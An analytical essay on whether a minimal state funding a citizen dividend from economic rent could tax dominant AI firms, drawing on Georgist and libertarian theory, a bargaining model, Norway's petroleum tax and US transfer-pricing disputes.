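# Can a Minimal State Tax AI Firms More Powerful Than Itself?

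## What a minimal-state dividend program is and why firm power threatens it

A minimal-state dividend program is a proposal to limit government to protecting people and property, enforcing contracts and running courts, and to share out wealth that nobody in particular earned. The state would fund itself by taxing economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource or a business in its present use. It would pay whatever is left over to citizens as an equal, unconditional citizen dividend. The idea draws on the work of libertarians, who want a small state, and the movement around the American writer Henry George (1839–1897), who wanted to fund the state from land rent. These two traditions often disagree.

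For most of its history, the program was meant to tax landowners. If a handful of AI firms came to produce most of an economy's output, they would receive much of the rent, and the state would depend on taxing them instead. These firms might be richer than the state, dominate its politics and hold security capabilities it lacks, so a minimal state might be unable to collect the tax.

### Rent on a city site and rent in a data center

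Suppose an office building in a city center brings in $3 million a year and costs $400,000 a year to maintain. It cost $20 million to build, and investors would not have built it for less than 8% a year, or $1.6 million. That minimum is a normal return. Tenants pay the remaining $1 million for the location, because they want to be near customers, trains and other firms. This $1 million is rent, because the land would be there whether or not anyone received the money.

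A tax that takes $900,000 of the ground rent gives the owner no reason to behave differently. Nobody can make less land or move it elsewhere, and the tenants already pay as much as the location is worth to them, so the owner cannot pass the tax on. A $900,000 tax on the building, by contrast, cuts the investors' return to 3.5%, which is too low for investors to fund the next building.

Suppose an AI firm has spent $100 billion on chips, data centers and research, and its investors required a 12% annual return for the risk, or $12 billion a year. The firm earns $30 billion a year because only two or three rivals can build anything comparable. The $18 billion above what investors required is rent. The state could take nearly all of it, and the investment would still have been worth making. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) extends the old argument for taxing land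 to monopoly profit for this reason.

They also warn that high profits may only be the reward for a risk taken earlier. This is why economists say that such a tax distorts little in practice, although in pure theory it distorts nothing. Suppose four firms each invest $100 billion. Three earn nothing and the fourth earns $48 billion a year, for an average return of 12%, exactly what investors required. The winner seems to have $36 billion of excess profit, but taxing half of it would cut the expected return to 7.5%, and a sensible investor would have backed none of the four. A tax that also compensated the three losers would avoid the problem, but Korinek and Lockwood think this would be hard to put into practice.

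### From Paine's fund to Altman's

The dividend is older than the single tax. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine held that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. Cultivators owned the value they added, but not the earth itself, so every proprietor owed the community a ground-rent. He also meant to draw on inheritance taxes, and to pay each person fifteen pounds at twenty-one and ten pounds a year from fifty. The money was compensation for a lost inheritance, and he insisted that he was pleading for "a right, and not a charity".

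George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), proposed a bolder tax but was vaguer about the payment. He wanted the state to take nearly all land rent and abolish every other tax. He considered having the state own the land and lease it out, but rejected the plan because it would enlarge the government and invite favoritism and corruption. Instead, landowners could keep their titles and a percentage of the rent, which would cost the public less than running a leasing agency. Pullen (2001), in *Henry George's Land Reform*, finds in this an unstated distinction between possessing land and owning it. George wrote that the state would become the universal landlord "without assuming a single new function", which is much of the plan's appeal for anyone who wants a small state. The movement was largely forgotten by the 1930s, according to a review of the book at Econlib, and housing prices are now reviving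 interest in it.

Fred Foldvary, an American economist, helped to give the combined position its name, geolibertarianism, in the early 1980s. Geolibertarians join George's tax to a libertarian state: people keep all they make and earn, the rent of nature pays for the few public functions, and the surplus goes back to residents in equal shares. (Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, is the example that supporters often cite.)

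Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He proposed an American Equity Fund with two sources of funding. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of cash and shares, which he estimated would be worth about $13,500 a decade later.

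Altman's arithmetic is roughly right. He started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, doubled both over ten years, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, of which 2.5% is $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. More than three fifths of it would come from companies. The $3.4 trillion is about two thirds of everything the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025, so a state that did little else would still collect a very large amount of money.

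Only the land half of the plan is Georgist. A levy on a company's market value falls on the normal return as well as on rent. A firm that earned no rent, just 8% on its value, would give up nearly a third of its earnings. Altman accepted the risk and asked that the rate stay well below companies' average growth. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript, he called his economic and policy ideas "probably bad" and meant them as a starting point. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the spirit of the plan but worried about administration and avoidance. In *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Altman was still saying nobody knew what to do about AI's effect on the balance between labor and capital. By that summer there were rival plans. Fortune's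 *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) compares two of them, OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and a bill for a compulsory scheme from Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Whose property is the rent?

Many libertarians reject such a program. The standard account of the minimal state is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick's state protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. It pays no dividend, because he argued that any state that does more violates somebody's rights. In his view, taxing justly acquired holdings to benefit others takes what belongs to their owners, and a tax on earnings is comparable to forced labor.

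Georgists reply that rent was never private property, so collecting it takes nothing from anyone. The two sides share a test. Nozick allowed people to appropriate unowned things only if this left others no worse off, and Paine asked that nobody born into civilization be worse off than if they had been born before it. Nozick believed that a working market easily passes, while Paine thought that millions of poor Europeans were worse off than they would have been before civilization.

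Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who wanted no state at all, raised a more practical objection. If the state takes the whole rent, land sells for nothing, and assessors lose the prices they used to work out the rent. George was willing to leave owners a share of the rent, which partly answers this objection.

AI is a harder case for Georgists than they may expect, because a libertarian can accept a land tax without accepting a tax on AI profits. Paine held that the value of an improvement belongs to the improver, and AI models, unlike land, are made by people. The efficiency argument covers any rent, including the profit of a firm that simply got far ahead. The argument from justice is narrower, covering the land under data centers, the radio spectrum, and plausibly the part of profit that rests on patents and other privileges the state grants. One could extend it to training data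 because millions of people wrote the text, much as Altman says the surrounding society creates the value of land, but that argument is still unsettled.

### Small in scope, strong in enforcement

Even if the dispute over the tax is settled in its favor, a problem of power remains. Francis Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) distinguishes a state's scope, which is how many things it does, from its strength, which is how well it can carry out and enforce them. The two vary separately. One government may run airlines and steel mills but fail to collect its taxes, while another does little but does it reliably. A state can therefore be both small and strong. Nozick's minimal state is meant to be both, since it has to prevail over every private user of force on its territory.

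The objection is therefore that the program may need a strong state despite its small scope, because it depends on one kind of income and a few firms hold most of that income. This is a narrower claim than that small states are weak. To collect the money, the state needs enforcement capacity: information about the firms, staff who can understand it, courts that the firms obey, some leverage over the firms and, ultimately, force. Without this capacity, the state can pay only as large a dividend as the firms are willing to fund. But building it makes the state powerful and may require it to take on new functions, which is what libertarians set out to prevent.

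George could promise that he needed no new machinery because land is visible and can't be moved, and in most countries it has many owners, few of whom could defy a tax office alone. An AI firm's rent has none of these features to the same degree. Altman's short essay already proposes much more machinery than George had in mind, though none of it is outlandish. It suggests "a corps of powerful federal assessors" for land, a test based on American revenue to catch companies that move offshore, and special rules for large companies that stay private. Citizens would be unable to sell or borrow against their future payments. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising the tax without limit.

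"More powerful than the state" can mean several things, and they need not arrive together.

- **Output.** The firms produce most of what the economy makes, so the state's revenue depends on their cooperation.
- **Political influence.** The firms can outspend everyone else in shaping the law, including the law that sets their own tax.
- **Coercive capability.** The firms could resist collection or threaten the collector, with weapons, with cyberattacks or through control of systems on which the state's own defense relies. Libertarian theory has some room for this, since Nozick has the state itself grow out of a dominant private protection agency.

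A firm might produce half of a country's output and still be unable to stop officials from seizing its property. Another firm of modest size might control the committee that writes the tax code. These kinds of power need different remedies, since better auditors would not loosen a firm's control over the legislature.

The premise is far from true today, at least on output. The US federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. Alphabet, the parent of Google and one of the largest companies that build frontier AI models, reported audited revenue of a little over $400 billion for calendar 2025, roughly 8% of federal receipts, and most of that revenue came from advertising. The public figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly unaudited run rates, which scale up a recent month's sales to a full year, and none reported so far reaches 5% of federal receipts. These comparisons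 overstate the firms' resources, because companies have to pay their costs out of revenue. The case for worry depends on an economy in which AI does most of the work and a few firms own the AI, and nobody knows whether or when such an economy will come about.

In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, the philosopher Sterri notes that governments have had little success in taxing these companies and sees no reason to expect better when the companies are bigger and the wealth of nations depends on them. Sterri adds that workers won the institutions of the welfare state partly because they could stop production by striking, which workers replaced by AI cannot do.

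The second point seems stronger to me, and it does not depend on today's tax returns. The first is a little hasty, because low collection today may reflect what legislatures chose to tax as much as what they were able to tax. A government with no wages left to tax would have more reason to try taxing firms, though it would also have more to lose if the firm paying the tax left.

### What Korinek and Lockwood ask, and what they leave open

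The economic case for trying gets stronger as wages matter less. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, by the figures in Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, the plain-language companion to their working paper. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council; the article states that the company had no input.) In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

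(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when take-home pay falls. Put ε at 0.5. With capital taking a third of income, the ceiling is 50% of output. With capital taking 90%, it is under 10%, and reaching it would require a 95% tax on wages.

Separating rent from normal returns brings only a modest gain now, because capital's share of output is only about a third. The gain is much larger in an economy that runs on capital. Korinek and Lockwood list possible sources of rent: land, spectrum, orbital slots, rare earth deposits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profit in a concentrated AI industry. Where the state can isolate such rents, it could tax them at rates close to 100% without discouraging investment.

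This partly supports the Georgist program. For an economy with little labor income, they mainly propose a consumption tax, which also falls on rents when the owners spend them. They propose taxing capital itself only at a later stage, when AI systems absorb resources for purposes that no human consumes. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly tax on AI capital at that stage equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, with rent taxes on top.

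This analysis addresses which tax does the least harm for the money it raises, not whether anyone can make the firms pay. The working paper says little about that second question, acknowledging in one sentence that pure rents are hard to identify and tax for reasons of implementation and political economy. In its model of the later stage, a single AI entity owns all the capital in the economy, the government announces a tax rate, and the entity decides only how much to spend and how much to reinvest. It cannot hide its income, leave, lobby for a lower rate or refuse to pay.

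## How much a state can take: a bargaining model

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the state announces a rate and the AI entity pays it. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi instead assumed that rulers take as much as they can, and examined what limits them. How much they can take depends on their bargaining power, meaning who controls resources that the other side needs. It also depends on transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding out what people earn, watching the collectors and punishing those who don't pay. The ruler's time horizon matters too, because a ruler who expects to fall next year cares little about revenue in ten years. Levi called this predatory rule. A geolibertarian state is also supposed to collect all the rent it can, though the label sounds unfair to a state that pays everything out as a dividend.

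### Bandits and majorities

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people would prefer a ruler who robs them every year to bandits who rob them once. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits. Roving bandits take everything, so nobody has a reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" monopolizes theft and takes only part of what people produce, because they will then produce more for him to tax. He also pays for order and public works when these increase his revenue. He raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue.

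Olson concluded that a democratic majority would choose a lower tax rate than an autocrat. Suppose the rate that raises the most revenue is one third, so that the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. The autocrat gains that dollar but loses a third of the three dollars in other tax revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the national income in the market loses another dollar in earnings.

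This is awkward for a dividend program in an AI economy, because if most citizens lived on the dividend and earned almost nothing in the market, they would lose Olson's reason for restraint and want the same tax rate as the autocrat. Democracy doesn't rule this out. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, applies Levi's framework to a city where politicians bargained implicitly with a poor majority, and concludes that the result was predatory rule.

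Olson's account of the bandit may also be too optimistic. In *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001), the ruler can leave people worse off than organized banditry or anarchy would, because he chooses public goods that increase revenue and then adjusts the tax. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) questions whether a ruler with a large and lasting stake in the economy wants it to grow. Economic development tends to shift political power, so the ruler may oppose it, and a larger stake or a longer view can make this more likely. Similarly, a government might hold back an AI firm whose growth would increase the dividend, because that growth would also make the firm harder to control.

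### Leaving, hiding, refusing and lobbying

A simple model can illustrate Levi's constraints with numbers, though it comes from no published work and every input is invented. One firm earns rent R of $1 trillion a year in a country of 340 million people. The state taxes this rent at a rate t and divides the revenue equally among the people. The firm cares only about money, and it can leave the country, hide its rent, refuse to pay or lobby for a lower rate.

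Start with leaving. A share s of the rent is location-specific, which means the firm can earn it only by operating or selling in this country. If the firm stays, it keeps (1 − t)R. If it leaves, it gives up the location-specific rent, pays a foreign tax rate t′ on the rest, and bears a moving cost of m a year. It therefore stays while

t ≤ 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t′) + m/R

Let s be 0.4, t′ be 0.15 and m be zero. Abroad, the firm would earn $600 billion and keep $510 billion after tax. The state can therefore take up to $490 billion, a rate of 49%, which is enough to pay each person about $1,440 a year.

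George's land tax is the case where s equals 1, and the state can take the whole rent. When s is zero and moving is free, the state can charge no more than the foreign government does. If t′ is 0.15, each ten-point increase in s raises the highest tax the state can charge by 8.5 points.

With a single firm, a mistake about s can be very expensive. Suppose the state believes s is 0.4 and charges 49%, but the true figure is 0.3. The real ceiling is 40.5%, so the firm leaves and the state collects nothing. If the state had instead charged 40.5% when it could have charged 49%, it would have lost only $85 billion. A cautious state would set its rate well below its best estimate of the ceiling, and the firm has a strong incentive to make s look small.

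The firm can also stay and hide its rent. Let p be the chance that the tax office finds a hidden dollar, and let f be the penalty as a share of the tax owed. Hiding is profitable when p(1 + f) is below 1, whatever the tax rate. With p at 0.3 and f at 0.2, the firm expects to pay 36 cents for each dollar of tax it tries to avoid. To make hiding unprofitable, the state would have to raise its detection rate to about 83%, or its penalty to about 233% of the tax.

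Suppose the firm can hide only half its rent, because customers' records reveal the rest. At a rate of 49%, the state collects $245 billion on the visible half and expects to recover $88 billion on the hidden half. That makes about $333 billion, or $980 a person.

The state might try to make up the loss with a higher rate. The firm is now paying only a third of its rent, so it would stay even if the official rate rose to 72%. But a firm that reported everything would leave at any rate above 49%, so high rates combined with poor auditing would drive out the honest firms first.

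A firm could also report its rent accurately and refuse to pay. Let π be the chance that the state can enforce its demand, and X be what the firm loses if it does. The firm complies while

t ≤ πX/R

If the state is certain to win and the firm would lose a full year's rent, this ceiling is 100%, and only the threat of leaving limits the tax. If π falls to 0.2, the ceiling is 20%. A larger home market would then add nothing to the dividend, because the firm can avoid paying without leaving.

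| Situation | Tax rate | State collects | Dividend per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm can leave, hides nothing | 49% | $490 billion | $1,440 |
| Firm can leave, hides half its rent | 49% | $333 billion | $980 |
| Enforcement is weak, firm hides nothing | 20% | $200 billion | $590 |
| Enforcement is weak, firm hides half its rent | 20% | $136 billion | $400 |

A bigger punishment can make up for a low chance of enforcement. If the state could seize assets worth ten years' rent to the firm, even a 5% chance of success would support a 49% tax. But this power is dangerous if the government has a short time horizon. Olson pointed out that such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during his time in power. Ten years' rent is $10 trillion, and a 49% tax would take about twenty years to raise that much. A government thinking only of the next four years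 would be tempted to seize the assets, and a firm that expected this would invest less.

Lobbying changes the rate the state chooses, not the highest rate it could charge. If a campaign adds q to the probability that the legislature will cut the rate by Δ, it is worth qΔR a year to the firm. An added 10% chance of a ten-point cut is worth $10 billion a year, so the firm gains by spending anything less than that.

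The cut would cost each citizen about $294 a year, so the lobbying campaign reduces each citizen's expected dividends by about $29. Together, citizens have as much at stake as the firm. But a citizen who fights the campaign bears the full burden of that effort and receives one part in 340 million of the benefit. Olson used the same reasoning to explain why large populations rarely organize to protect a common interest, even when the total gain would be enormous.

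### Who is party to the bargain

The model's firm pays only when paying is cheaper than the alternatives, but real taxpayers are often more cooperative. Levi, in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006), described "quasi-voluntary compliance", a willingness to cooperate backed by coercion. People comply more readily when they get something in return and when officials are honest and follow due process. Cooperation weakens when the government loses its monopoly on force.

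A minimal state has less to offer here than a larger one, and a firm that could protect itself would value the state's protection less. The firm's security capabilities could therefore both lower π and remove one of its reasons to pay willingly.

The citizens who receive the dividend are in a weak position too. Levi's theory, as Blanton and Fargher (2009) describe it in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, predicts that rulers who depend on taxes from a broad public have to bargain with that public, so they provide more public goods and accept limits on their power. It predicts that rulers who depend on a narrow source of revenue have less reason to do either. If an AI firm supplied most of the revenue, the government would need the firm's cooperation more than the citizens'. Citizens who paid no tax could still vote, but they couldn't pressure the government by threatening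 to withhold revenue.

### How capable AI would have to be

The dividends in the table are small because $1 trillion is split among 340 million people. The rent might be far larger in an economy run by AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how productive AI would have to become before the state's share of its earnings could fund a basic income of $12,000 a year for each American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP.

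Nayebi divides the economy into tasks. Machines can do 42% of them and people do the rest. The two kinds of task are poor substitutes for each other, so human work remains a bottleneck however good the machines get. A number γ measures how productive AI is on the automatable tasks, with automation before AI set at 1. As γ rises, a larger share of income goes to the owners of the machines. Operating and compliance costs absorb a share c of this income, and the state captures a share Θ of what remains. The lowest γ that funds a transfer B out of total output Y is

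γ* = [ (B/Y) / (Θ(1 − c)k) ]^0.66

where k combines the share of automatable tasks, general productivity and the capital stock. It works out at about 0.14 on Nayebi's US figures.

Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, the midpoint of official estimates of the effective federal corporate tax rate, and the cost share at 60%, based on an outside estimate of OpenAI's profit margins. With these inputs, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. The threshold falls to 3.2 if the state captures a third of the income, and rises to 7.7 at the corporate tax rate of the United Arab Emirates.

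Because of the exponent, each doubling of the public share reduces the threshold by about 37%, so the first increases lower it the most. Nayebi concludes that a moderate public share can substitute for a good deal of progress in AI, and that full nationalization would add less. Expensive oversight would undo part of the gain. With the public share at one third, the threshold is roughly 3 if costs take half the income, and roughly 5 if they take three quarters.

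However, the figure of 5.6 implies that AI capital income exceeds GDP, which is impossible because it is part of GDP. At today's public share, the state would receive 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, or 5.8% of AI capital income, so raising 11% of GDP would require AI capital income of about 1.9 times GDP. The formula allows this because it fixes the ratio of capital to output and puts no upper limit on capital's share of income. The threshold of 3.2 is possible, but it requires AI capital income of about 83% of GDP. At today's capture rate, a smaller transfer of 5% of GDP would require about 86%.

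This makes the public share more important than the paper suggests. Even if AI's owners received all national income, the state would need to take at least 27.5% of what remained after costs to fund the full transfer. Better AI could make up for a lower public share only if it also cost less to run. If costs fell to 20% of income, the minimum public share would be about 14%.

The bargaining model gives some possible values for that share. The comparison is rough because Nayebi's model applies the tax to all AI capital income, not just rent. A state that captures 49% or 33% passes the 27.5% test. A state facing both hiding and weak enforcement captures 13.6% and fails, however capable AI becomes.

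Nayebi assumes the public share without explaining what determines it. The paper's tax rates are scenarios, not estimates of what countries would collect, and it leaves out strategic profit shifting, where firms move profits to avoid tax. It finds that a concentrated AI industry lowers the threshold, since firms with market power earn more for the state to tax, although Nayebi does not offer this as an argument for monopoly. In that calculation, the state captures the same share whether it faces one firm or ten. A dominant firm would probably be harder to tax, because losing it would cost the state most of its revenue and because the firm would keep the whole benefit of any tax cut it lobbied for.

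## Finding and measuring the rent

In the bargaining model, weak auditing cost the state $157 billion a year. To avoid such a loss, a tax office has to decide who owes the tax, separate rent from normal returns, and price transactions between units of the same company. It then has to audit the accounts, issue an assessment, defend it in court and collect the money. A failure at any step can cost the state most of the tax.

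### How Norway taxes oil

Norway's tax on offshore oil and gas is a rent tax that works. Parliament passed it almost unanimously in June 1975, over the companies' protests. Industriminne Valhall's *Rows over royalties*, an industrial history, recounts that during the dispute a press release declared one marginal field, South-East Tor, uneconomic to develop. Nobody has developed the field since, but the industry stayed in Norway.

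Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8%, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. They deduct the company tax before calculating the special tax, so together the two take 78% of each additional krone of profit. The combined rate has been 78% since 1992, according to *Taxation and investment decisions*.

Such a rate would stop investment if it fell on the normal return. Norway avoids this by sharing the costs. Companies deduct an investment from the special tax base in the year they make it, and if this leaves them with a loss, the state pays them the special-tax value of that loss a year later. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a single tax of this kind at 70%. A company invests 100 million kroner and gets 70 million back from the state, so it has put in 30 million of its own. If the project later pays out 110 million,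 the company keeps 33 million. It has earned 10% on its own money, the same return as without the tax.

The refund also solves the problem of the four AI firms that invested $100 billion each, only one of which succeeded. Under the same 70% tax, the state would pay out $280 billion at the start and then collect $33.6 billion a year from the winner. The state would earn 12% on its payout, the same return the investors required, so the tax doesn't discourage anyone from trying. But a minimal state that lives on rent would have to find the $280 billion before any rent came in. It could instead let firms carry their losses forward with interest, which costs nothing at the start but gives nothing to a firm that never makes a profit.

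Oil companies often sell crude to their own affiliates, and a low price would move the profit out of Norway. The prices that units of one company charge each other, called transfer prices, determine the country in which profit appears. For most crude, Norway ignores the company's price. A Petroleum Price Board meets every quarter and sets a "norm price", its estimate of what independent parties would have paid, which companies must use to calculate their taxable income. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Petroleum Price Board and the norm prices* explains that companies can meet the board before it decides and appeal to the ministry afterwards. For natural gas, the state uses the actual sale price.

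The office that runs the tax had 51 employees in 2015, out of 6,525 in the whole tax administration, according to the Norwegian government's staffing table, *Antall ansatte i Skatteetaten fordelt på ulike enheter*. BI Norwegian Business School's *Securing the oil tax*, an undated profile of one of the auditors, reports about 50 oil companies and about as many staff. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026* puts the companies' tax for 2025 at about NOK 343 billion. If the office is still about that size, it collects nearly NOK 7 billion per employee.

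Companies pay in ten instalments, starting on August 1 of the year in which they earn the income, so the state collects the estimated tax before it issues the final assessment. According to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Petroleum tax authorities and the tax assessment process*, companies file a return by the end of April, and the tax office usually issues its assessment in late November or early December. Auditors can spend days on a company's premises if letters and calls don't settle a question. An independent board of seven specialists hears appeals, and a company that loses there can go to court. Some cases take years, and the office always has several in progress.

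Norway has some advantages that its tax office did not create. Oil comes from a fixed place, officials can count the barrels, and it sells on a world market. The state also owns part of the industry. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* estimates that direct stakes in oil fields and shares in the oil company Equinor brought in about NOK 274 billion of the state's NOK 656 billion from petroleum in 2025. The state sees the bills for fields in which it has a direct stake because it pays a share of the costs, so the fifty tax officials probably account for only part of what Norway spends on understanding its oil industry.

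### The same steps for an AI firm

An oil license identifies the company that owes the tax. An AI service may depend on a chip designer, a data-center owner, a model developer and the company that sells the finished application, and any of them can end up with the rent. Suppose customers pay $100 for a service that costs $60 to provide, including normal returns. The model developer may collect the $40 of rent this year. If rivals then catch up with its model but everyone still needs the same scarce chips, the chip designer can raise its prices and take the $40. Or the rent may go to whoever owns data that nobody else can get. In either case, a rent tax on "AI developers" would collect nothing, although the total rent is still $40.

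In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe a similar problem with a tax on electricity. The taxpayer could be the developer, the company deploying the model or the owner of the data center. It is also unclear which electricity counts as AI use, because ordinary search traffic produces training data too. A rent tax on every large company, whatever it sells, would avoid the need for these definitions and follow the rent as it moved, but the state would have to audit many more companies.

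The next step is to separate rent from the normal return. Norway's method makes this easier because companies deduct their costs immediately, so officials don't have to estimate the return each company required. But officials still have to decide what counts as a cost. An AI firm could pay part of its rent to a few hundred star researchers as salaries and deduct all of it.

Tax breaks for research add another boundary to dispute. *Meta Cut Its Tax Bill by Nearly $3.9 Billion Last Year* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Meta claimed nearly $3.9 billion in US research credits for 2025, partly by treating AI data centers as "pilot models". *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* (Collins, 2026) gives a larger figure for the saving and reports doubts about whether these data centers are really experimental. In its filings, Meta acknowledges uncertainty about its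 claims. Disputes like this one would make up most of the tax office's work during a build-out, when a firm is spending heavily and may report losses for years.

Internal prices are harder still. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a firm can license it to a foreign subsidiary without moving any equipment. No world market sets a price for that license, because leading developers seldom sell the weights of their best models and no two models are the same. A firm with its own data centers also charges itself for computing time. The Norwegian method might work here, since companies rent out chips by the hour and a board could set a norm price for an hour on a standard chip. The board would have far less market evidence for pricing the model itself.

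Auditors would need to understand all of this well enough to challenge the people who built it. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent. They also see an advantage in using the tax system, because companies already know how to file and governments already know how to audit. That experience applies to payroll and sales records, but it helps less with valuing a model that has no market price.

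### How long the US takes to price an intangible

In 2010, Facebook gave an Irish subsidiary rights to its platform, technology and brands, so that some of its profit from outside the US and Canada was taxable in Ireland at a lower rate. Facebook valued the rights at $6.3 billion. The US Internal Revenue Service valued them at $19.9 billion and challenged the company in 2016. In 2025, the US Tax Court allowed the agency's method but corrected some of its numbers, setting the value at about $7.8 billion.

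The court still had to decide how to turn $7.8 billion into yearly royalties. On September 29, 2026, it rejected the agency's single rate and let Meta use its own payment structure, according to *Mark Zuckerberg dan Meta Menang di Pengadilan Pajak AS* (2026), an Indonesian news report. The ruling came sixteen years after the deal. AI models go out of date within a year or two, so a court working at this pace would be valuing a product that nobody had used for more than a decade.

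The agency can also use hindsight to raise a company's taxable income, under a "periodic adjustment" rule, if an intangible turns out to be much more profitable than its original price implied. This would suit AI, since nobody knows what a new model will earn. But when the agency applied the rule to Meta for 2017 to 2019, the company objected that the agency was valuing the same assets twice, according to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*. Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reports that Meta is also challenging the agency's regulations in a dispute over a tax bill of nearly $16 billion.

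Microsoft's dispute covers even older income. It began with a 2012 audit of transfer pricing, according to Fortune (2023). In September 2023, the IRS proposed that Microsoft pay another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft said in *An update on our IRS tax audit* (2023) that the proposal was not final and that it had since changed its corporate structure. The company had settled part of the dispute by July 2026, but its annual report that month still listed every year after 2003 as under audit or open to audit. The disputed $28.9 billion equals about ten weeks of Microsoft's operating income, which was $155 billion that year.

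These sums are claims, and they may be too high. In the Facebook case, the court's valuation was only about a ninth of the way from the company's to the agency's. The cases are better evidence of delay than of how much tax the companies avoided. US law allows a company to contest a bill in the Tax Court before paying it, whereas Norway's oil companies pay instalments from the start. Interest makes up for some of the delay, but a citizen who needs this year's dividend can't wait twenty years for a judgment.

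### Building the tax office before the rent arrives

Fiscal capacity is the part of enforcement capacity used to find and measure taxable income and collect tax on it. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009) and later work, the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat it as an investment. In their basic model, a government spends money now to raise the highest tax rate that the state can enforce in the next period. It cannot raise that limit immediately when a need arises, so a state that has not invested in advance is limited to its existing capacity.

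In a stripped-down version, a government invests if

v × ΔT > C

where C is the cost today, ΔT is the extra revenue that the capacity will make possible later, and v is how much the present government values a dollar that a future government will spend. The trouble is usually v. It is high if everyone expects to need the money for a common purpose, such as a war. It is low if the government expects to lose office to opponents who will spend the money on their own supporters. A country can therefore remain weak even when the investment would easily pay for itself.

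A rule that everyone must receive an equal dividend would help here. Suppose the governing party's supporters are half the population, and the party thinks it has a 20% chance of still being in office when the money arrives. Its supporters can expect 20 cents of each extra dollar if the winner keeps everything, but 50 cents if the law divides the money equally. The rule has to be credible, though, and a party confident of staying in office would find it less attractive.

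The IRS shows how quickly a state can undo such an investment. In 2022, Congress gave the agency about $80 billion over ten years, but later took back roughly half. The National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the agency, reported in June 2025 that the workforce had fallen from about 102,000 to about 76,000 since January. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that by March 2025 the agency had lost, or was about to lose, nearly a third of its revenue agents, who carry out audits. Norway's example of fifty officials suggests that total staff numbers matter less than having enough specialists for each large taxpayer, but the IRS cuts affected specialists too.

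A minimal state would find it especially hard to invest early. While AI rents are small, an office of expensive specialists looks like the waste the program promised to end. Once the rents are large, the firms can hire those specialists away and have much more reason to oppose the office. Libertarians also object that a later government could use the same office to collect taxes unrelated to rent.

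### Taxes that need fewer auditors

A state could tax sales of AI services instead of trying to measure profit. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers often charge for each token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage surcharge to the price. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so a firm could not avoid the tax by moving its data centers. The tax would cover final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else.

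Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed nearly the reverse, a tax on large corporate users that spared consumers. He wanted to charge "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not specify the fraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Firms usually sell a million tokens for less than $100. If the unit is a token, a tax of a tenth of a cent would add $1,000 to that price, while a tax of a millionth of a cent would add one cent.

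Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that a tax is in trouble if nobody can say what one token is. The number of tokens in a sentence varies with the model and the language. Under a flat charge per token, a firm could cut its tax by making each token cover more text. The percentage surcharge partly avoids this problem because it applies to the amount billed, but the firm could then base its prices on something other than tokens, such as a share of the customer's savings.

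Irwin and colleagues describe how a firm could cheat by overcharging its customers while reporting fewer tokens to the state, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or concealing tokens that the model produces while working out an answer. They propose that cloud companies check the counts from outside. If this fails, the state would charge a norm rate for each type of model, an idea they take from Norway, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's inner workings. They acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now every audit would require this inspection.

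The comparison with Norway is also of limited help, because Norway's officials estimate the price of oil but measure the quantity, whereas a norm rate for tokens would have to estimate the quantity. The outside check disappears if the AI firm owns its data centers, and a company that runs a free model on its own chips never issues a bill for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring the chips themselves. They compare this with a tax on computing operations, which would be easier to audit, but a firm could halve that tax by producing the same text with half the computation.

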